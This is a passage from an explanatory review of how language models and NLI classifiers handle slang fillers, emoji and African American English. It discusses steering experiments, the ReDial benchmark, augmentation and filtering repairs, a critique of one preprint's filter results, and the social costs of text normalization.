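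The researchers used sentences that contain the same word in a literal or a slang sense, such as "fire" in "there was a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". This prevents a feature from looking informal just because it responds to a particular word. For each of 131,072 features, they measured how often it was active on slang uses of a word and subtracted how often it was active on literal uses. They did this separately for English, Hebrew and Russian and took the 100 features with the largest differences in each language. Nine features were in all three lists at layer 9 of the network, and ten at layer 20. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was below one feature and the largest was seven.

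To see whether the shared features influence what the model writes, they averaged the features' directions into one vector $\mathbf{v}$ and added it to the model's internal vector $\mathbf{h}$ at every generated token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the output less formal, and a negative one made it more formal. The model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when $\alpha$ was strongly negative. One continuation with a positive $\alpha$ was "LIT last night!"

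The effect also appeared in six languages that weren't used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, which correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ratings in the four languages where people checked them.

Kialy and colleagues measured the formality of the output, not the accuracy of inferences. Gemma evidently has internal features that distinguish many slang uses from literal ones, but those features don't determine whether a word is part of the claim. "Fire" in the film example and "no cap" at the end of a caption are both informal, but only "fire" describes the film.

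An NLI version of the experiment could subtract $\mathbf{v}$ while Gemma reads hypotheses that end in fillers. If Gemma then predicted fewer false contradictions, the informal features would be part of the cause. The subtraction would also have to leave Gemma's reading of "That movie was straight fire" unchanged, because the slang in that sentence expresses the claim.

### Reasoning questions in African American English

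Tests with known right answers come closer to the second ability. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 programming, logic, mathematics and planning questions in both standard English and AAE. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the standard English versions in AAE, keeping the numbers and conditions the same. Other AAE speakers then checked that the wording was natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there.

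The researchers ran the models between September and December 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these models. "Step by step" means that the researchers prompted the model to reason before answering.

| Model | Prompt | Standard English | AAE | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Direct | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
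| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Step by step | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 70.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Direct | 62.8 | 56.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Direct | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |

Averaged over all the models with direct prompts, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%, a relative drop of about 11%:

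$$\frac{59.7 - 52.9}{59.7} \approx 0.11$$

The small Llama model scored only 2.5% on the planning questions in standard English, so it had almost no points to lose there. Its loss of 0.9 points therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than the large one. A more capable model can lose more points because it can solve more of the original questions.

Planning questions also account for most of GPT-4o's large overall loss, about four-fifths of it. These questions describe several tasks, some of which can happen at the same time, and ask how long the whole plan takes. GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in AAE. With a step-by-step prompt, it fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. Step-by-step prompting isn't a reliable remedy, though, since it increased GPT-4's overall loss.

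OpenAI's o1, which was trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had the smallest loss of the GPT models, though the loss was still statistically significant. This is some evidence that reasoning models handle non-standard English better, but it comes from one early reasoning model.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the AAE questions were harder simply because their wording was less predictable to the models. They added typos to the standard questions until the text was about as unpredictable as the AAE versions. The larger models did better on the questions with typos than on the AAE versions, so unpredictable wording can't be the whole explanation.

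Applying AAE grammar rules automatically also reduced accuracy less than the human rewriting did, so the 0.8-point loss that Ziems and colleagues found on NLI may understate the problem. Rules can miss whole phrases that speakers would use, such as "wrap it up" in place of "encode". GPT-4o tended to lose more accuracy on questions with more of these distinctive words, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

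ReDial doesn't isolate fillers such as "no cap", which could be dropped from a caption without losing meaning. One of its programming questions began "you gon' write a python function", where the informal wording was part of the instruction. GPT-4o read this as a general statement and missed the instruction to use a particular function name. ReDial also has no human accuracy scores for the AAE versions, so some of the drop may have occurred because the rewriting made instructions less clear.

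### Irrelevant wording in medical prompts

Patients often add words that don't bear on the medical question. *Am I eligible?* (2025), which applies NLI to clinical trial recruitment, describes patients' writing as longer and less precise than doctors' and often full of fear or anger. According to the study, a matching system must handle such wording if patients are to look for trials themselves. A system that compares a patient's own description with a trial's entry conditions faces much the same problem as a model reading "deadass" in a hypothesis.

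Language models understand many informal descriptions of symptoms. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) reviews reports that ChatGPT could turn "feels like pins and needles in my arms" into the medical term paraesthesia. It also warns that language models can misunderstand unusual slang and rare dialect phrases. Translating a complaint again shows that a model knows what the words mean, but the patient's tone might still affect the model's advice.

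*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how language models and clinicians respond to changes in the gender, style or format of clinical case descriptions. Changes in gender and language style altered the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians', even though the clinical content was the same. Summaries written by a language model shifted the clinicians' decisions but not the models'. Some format changes may have hidden clinical details or made them less prominent, in which case a different decision could be reasonable.

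The filler tests don't include this comparison with clinicians. A model that changes its recommendations when a patient sounds anxious may be responding to a real clue if experienced doctors do the same, but the wording has probably misled it if they don't.

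## What repairs the error?

Adding slang to the fine-tuning data removes nearly all of the loss from the nine fillers. Aluguvelly fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on SNLI this way, and its accuracy on hypotheses ending in fillers rose from 80.19% to 89.44%, slightly above the 89.07% that the unrepaired model scored on clean text. But the test used the same nine fillers as the training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle new slang.

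Deleting the fillers before the model reads the text should work about as well if the fillers are known in advance. Aluguvelly's filter raised accuracy only to 82.36%, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that the filter finds every filler.

### How the three repairs work

Preprocessing changes the text, not the model. Before the tokenizer runs, a program expands substituted slang, turns emoji back into words and deletes the nine fillers. "Boys play football deadass" should reach the model as "Boys play football". *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022), which uses similar cleaning against deliberate attacks, describes the aim as returning inputs to the distribution the model was trained on.

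Augmentation changes the training data instead. The program copies each training pair with 50% probability, applies one randomly chosen edit to the copy and keeps the original label. The expected number of training pairs is

$$N' = N + 0.5N = 1.5N$$

This increases SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 825,000 and MultiNLI from 393,000 to about 590,000. The preprint says this "roughly doubles" the training set, but it increases it by only 50%. If the program makes the four kinds of edit equally often, about 137,500 of the SNLI copies contain a filler, or roughly 15,000 for each of the nine fillers.

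The model learns from these copies that "deadass" doesn't help predict the label, because each filler occurs about equally often with all three labels, as "uh" does in MultiNLI's premises.

The hybrid repair combines the two, fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset and cleaning the text before the model answers. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Clean text, no repair | Fillers, no repair | Fillers, preprocessing | Fillers, augmentation | Fillers, hybrid |
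|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.07 | 80.19 | 82.36 | 89.44 | 89.26 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.51 | 75.54 | 77.09 | 81.61 | 82.18 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.12 | 89.77 | 90.63 | 92.91 | 92.89 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.55 | 87.57 | 87.78 | 90.37 | 90.17 |

For fillers alone, the hybrid has little advantage over augmentation, which scored slightly higher in three of the four rows. The hybrid helps most for ELECTRA on SNLI text with all three edits, where it scored 88.93%, compared with 84.50% for augmentation. Aluguvelly found no statistically significant loss on clean text from any repair. The largest drop was 0.35 points, for the hybrid RoBERTa on MultiNLI.

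On SNLI pairs with fillers, the hybrid ELECTRA corrected 1,117 of the unrepaired model's mistakes. It also made roughly 230 new ones, about one for every five it corrected. Some of these changes would probably have occurred without the repair, because two separately fine-tuned models rarely agree on every pair.

The hybrid ELECTRA also beat GPT-4o-mini, which scored 86.26% on the same pairs. Aluguvelly concludes that the robustness gap is "a training choice, not a capacity constraint". That conclusion is reasonable for these nine fillers, since a model with only 14 million parameters learned to ignore them. But ELECTRA had trained on thousands of examples of each filler, while GPT-4o-mini's prompt contained none.

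### RoBERTa's failed training run

Augmentation didn't work for RoBERTa-large at first. Its accuracy stayed at 33.82%, about what a model would score by giving every pair the same label. Aluguvelly solved this with warmup, which starts training with very small adjustments to the weights. The learning rate $\eta_t$, which controls the size of the adjustment at step $t$, typically rises in a straight line to its maximum:

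$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{0.06\,T} \qquad \text{for } t \leq 0.06\,T$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps, about 77,000, so warmup lasted for about the first 4,600.

Aluguvelly suggests that informal text in the earliest batches destabilised the model. As evidence, Aluguvelly reports that the hybrid RoBERTa trained normally without warmup because preprocessing had cleaned the text. According to the methods section, however, the hybrid cleans text only when the model is in use. If so, the two runs had the same kind of training data, and one may have failed by chance. Repeating both runs several times would help show whether it did.

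The contradiction also makes the hybrid's results harder to interpret. If the program used a working filter to remove the fillers from the training text, the hybrid model couldn't have learned to ignore them.

### Why did the filter recover so little?

Aluguvelly reports that the filter has "100% recall", based on applying each edit to the validation examples and then reversing it. If the filter removes every filler, "Someone is near the water no cap" becomes "Someone is near the water" again. A fine-tuned model gives the same answer to the same input, so ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI should return to 89.05%, its score on clean text that went through the same preprocessing. The reported accuracy is 82.36%, which is about 660 fewer correct pairs.

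The share of the loss that the filter recovered is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{filler, filtered}} - A_{\text{filler}}}{A_{\text{clean, filtered}} - A_{\text{filler}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. A filter that restored the original text would give $R = 100\%$.

| Model and dataset | Clean text after filtering | Filler text after filtering | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.05 | 82.36 | 24% |
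| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.50 | 77.09 | 26% |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 92.97 | 90.63 | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.33 | 87.78 | 8% |

Preprocessing did much better with emoji, even though it restored the exact original word only 73% of the time. On SNLI, it recovered about 96% of the performance ELECTRA had lost because of emoji.

It is also odd that, after preprocessing, both models scored higher on text with all three edits than on text with fillers alone, on both datasets. On SNLI, ELECTRA scored 84.43% with all three edits and 82.36% with fillers alone. With a perfect filter, the models should have scored slightly lower on the text with all three edits, because some of the emoji would still have become the wrong words.

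"100% recall" may mean only that all nine fillers are on the filter's list. The program could still fail to delete some of them, such as the two-word phrases, or the evaluation may have used an earlier version of the filter. A leftover space at the end of the sentence could affect RoBERTa, whose tokenizer encodes spaces, but not ELECTRA, whose tokenizer discards them.

The preprint doesn't link to any code and seems to have no public repository. Aluguvelly could settle the question by listing the filtered sentences that differ from the originals.

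The discrepancy weakens one of the preprint's main arguments. Aluguvelly reports that preprocessing works better for emoji and augmentation works better for fillers, and infers that emoji and fillers cause errors in different ways. But if the filter had restored the clean text, ELECTRA would have scored about 89.05% on SNLI fillers with preprocessing, only 0.39 points below its score with augmentation.

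The emoji results don't consistently support the contrast either. Preprocessing clearly beat augmentation for ELECTRA on SNLI, 88.71% to 84.67%, but its lead for ELECTRA on MultiNLI was 0.02 points, about two pairs. For RoBERTa on SNLI, augmentation was slightly ahead, 92.74% to 92.70%, contrary to the preprint's claim that the pattern holds for both models and both datasets.

In ELECTRA, 93.6% of the emoji examples contain an [UNK] token, which is separate evidence that emoji cause a tokenizer problem. The success of augmentation on fillers is much weaker evidence of what caused those errors, because training on "deadass" could correct the model whether the original problem was an unfamiliar word, the misleading piece "dead" or a lack of overlap with the premise.

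### Would augmentation work on new slang?

Aluguvelly argues that a filter list can't keep up with new slang, whereas augmentation teaches a model to ignore such words by exposing it to them. But the augmentation program also draws its fillers from a fixed list, so the model might have learned either a general rule about slang at the end of a sentence or nine separate rules, one for each filler.

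A model can learn to ignore a particular phrase from few examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models already trained on MultiNLI and trained them a little more on Naik and colleagues' altered pairs. With 100 examples, one model regained over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on hypotheses ending in "and true is true", and likewise for "and false is not true". It stayed accurate on the original text. Aluguvelly's 137,500 filler copies may therefore be far more than necessary.

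Liu, Schwartz and Smith interpret such a quick recovery as a sign of a gap in the original training data. Extra training barely helped with spelling errors, which suggests a weakness in the models. It helped with number problems but reduced accuracy on the original text. The models had probably learned a shortcut, since 35% of the number problems had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were neutral.

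These tests used the same added phrases for training and evaluation, so they don't show whether a model can generalise to new ones. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this by changing one feature between training and evaluation. Their BERT model learned that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same, and applied the pattern to verbs that weren't in the extra training data.

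Comparing numbers was harder for the model to learn. After training on numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. Testing it only on the familiar range would have made it seem to have learned to compare numbers in general.

Aluguvelly's fillers need a similar test. One version would train on six fillers and evaluate on the other three, repeating this until each filler had been held out once. For the held-out fillers, the share of the loss that training recovers is

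$$G = \frac{A_{\text{unseen, trained}} - A_{\text{unseen, untrained}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{unseen, untrained}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 89% on clean text and 80% on text with three new fillers. If adding training examples with the other six fillers raises the second score to 87%, $G$ is about 78%, and the model has learned something general. If that score rises only to 81%, $G$ is about 11%, and users would still have problems with each new phrase.

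"Lowkey" and "highkey" should either both be held out or both be used in training, because they are so similar that training on one could make the other easy. The test should also put fillers at the start and in the middle of sentences, since the augmented model's training data had them only at the end.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, tested slang on Ru-Jev, a model that sorts Russian questions into categories. The model's newer release was trained on several wordings of each category name. The test renamed the categories in office slang, such as a word for "forecaster" in place of "weather", and excluded names that matched or shared an opening with anything in the training options. When the model chose among five categories, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 76.1% with the newer release.

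With eighteen categories, accuracy rose only from 36.9% to 41.9%, which could be chance. Performance on abbreviations didn't improve. The two releases also differed in other ways, so training on varied wording may not explain the whole gain. These slang words are the category names, so the model has to interpret them, whereas a model can get "no cap" right by ignoring it.

### Learning to ignore too much

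A model that learns to ignore "lowkey" and "bet" may also ignore them when they affect a sentence's meaning. Augmentation gives each copy the label of the original sentence, so the model learns that "The student is lowkey lost" has the same label as "The student is lost". Similarly, if the filter deletes "bet" wherever it occurs, it would turn "Two men made a bet" into "Two men made a".

The model trained on augmented data learned to ignore "no cap" at the end of a hypothesis. Accuracy on clean text is unlikely to reveal this, because few photo captions contain those words. Pairs that include literal uses would be a better test. For a premise about a man in a red cap waiting for a bus, "The man is waiting no cap" is an entailment and "The man has no cap" is a contradiction. Both hypotheses end with the phrase, but only the second uses it literally.

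Adding literal uses with the correct labels to the training data would probably reduce the risk. Removing "lowkey", "highkey" and "bet" from the automatic copies would help too, unless people check the labels.

A filter could also use context to decide what to delete. When Kialy and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels for 50 English sentences, the model had recognised all 25 slang uses and mistaken only one of the 25 literal uses for slang. But half of those sentences contained slang. If only one use of "bet" in a hundred were slang and the model made the same 4% error on literal uses, about four in five of its detections would be wrong:

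$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.04} \approx 0.20$$

The 4% figure is based on a single mistake, so it is very uncertain. The filter would also have to keep slang that contributes to the claim's meaning.

### More pretraining on informal text

Another option is to continue pretraining the model on real conversations before fine-tuning it on NLI. The model could then learn what "no cap" means from many contexts, without a list of fillers. No published experiment seems to have tested this on NLI pairs that contain fillers.

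Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, come closest to answering this question. They altered Wikipedia sentences in systematic ways and continued training BERT to restore masked words in the altered text. The table gives the percentage of masked tokens BERT restored correctly after training on different numbers of sentences.

| Change to the text | None | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
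|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar consonants swapped ("boots" becomes "poodz") | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Words replaced by narrower terms ("boot" becomes "buskin") | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| No change | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |

With the new spellings, progress slowed after about 2,600 sentences. With the new word uses, ten times as much text still brought a large gain. "Cap" in the sense of "lie" is more like the new word uses, because it gives a familiar spelling an unfamiliar meaning. This suggests that further pretraining could work but would need many examples of each word.

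The experiment used artificially altered encyclopedia text and one training run per result. A model could also learn where people say "no cap" and still treat it as part of the claim after fine-tuning on SNLI.

### Rewriting the text with a language model

Deleting fillers is a simple kind of text normalization, which makes informal writing more standard. *Adapting Sequence to Sequence models for Text Normalization in Social Media* (2019) argues that fixed word lists can't handle social media properly because new words appear daily. A language model can rewrite whole sentences without such a list, but it may change their meaning.

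Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared rewriting with more varied training. The task was to read a customer's first message to a chatbot and identify what the customer wanted. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on 13,000 messages from customers to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. People wrote less politely and less grammatically to the chatbots than to the human agents.

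For the training repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a terse version (such as "paris next month. flights hotels?") and a formal version of each training message. Training on all three versions raised accuracy by 2.9% compared with training on the originals alone. For the other repair, Claude rewrote the chatbot messages to resemble the training data, and accuracy fell by 1.9%.

These results suggest that training on varied language helps, but the differences are small. A relative change of 1.9% amounts to at most 26 of the 1,357 messages. The combined training set was also three times as large as the original. Training on only the terse versions lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they resembled the test messages more closely. If the same holds for NLI, adding slang copies to the clean pairs would work better than replacing the clean pairs with slang.

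Rewriting has worked better elsewhere. In *ViDia2Std* (2026), converting Vietnamese dialect into standard Vietnamese raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 51% to 62%. The conversion also caused 80 new errors, on about 5% of the sentences. For positive sentences, it introduced 28 errors and corrected only 12.

Rewriting can also supply missing information. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) describes an earlier system that filled in words and references omitted from Chinese conversations, which made it easier to detect what the speakers wanted. "Boys play football deadass" isn't missing any information about the boys, so a rewrite has less to add and can still introduce a mistake, such as "Boys play football seriously".

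Stronger models may make normalization unnecessary. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites studies in which large language models without normalization handled nonstandard online text better than earlier systems. A system that already uses a large model to rewrite each hypothesis could also prompt that model for the NLI label directly.

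### What normalization removes

Normalization can remove information about the writer even when the NLI label stays the same. A fact-checker may not need the emphasis that "no cap" or "deadass" conveys, but a system that judges tone or decides how to reply to a customer might.

Word choice can also show where people come from or which group they belong to. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) argues that normalization often treats the formal standard variety as the default and so erases this social meaning. Because much of this slang comes from African American English, a normalization filter would change some people's writing more than others'.

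Rewriting can remove much of the evidence of a writer's language background. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a classifier identified writers' backgrounds before and after language models rewrote their texts. After GPT-4o rewrote one set of older texts, the classifier recognised only 11.3% of the British English ones. It recognised more of the American English texts than before, which suggests that it was mistaking other writers' texts for American English.

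Rewriting dialect grammar can also change a sentence's factual claim. For example, a program might turn the habitual "He be driving" into "He is driving." A premise that a man drives every day supports the first sentence but doesn't show that he is driving now. Ziems and colleagues' joint training on standard English and AAE avoids this problem because the model takes the original wording as input.

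A system that normalizes text can also keep the original. *Resources for Turkish Natural Language Processing* (2022) mentions "non-destructive" normalization as useful for studying how people use nonstandard language. An NLI classifier could use the normalized copy while people and other programs use the original, which preserves the writer's tone and dialect. The classifier would still get the wrong claim if normalization had changed it.
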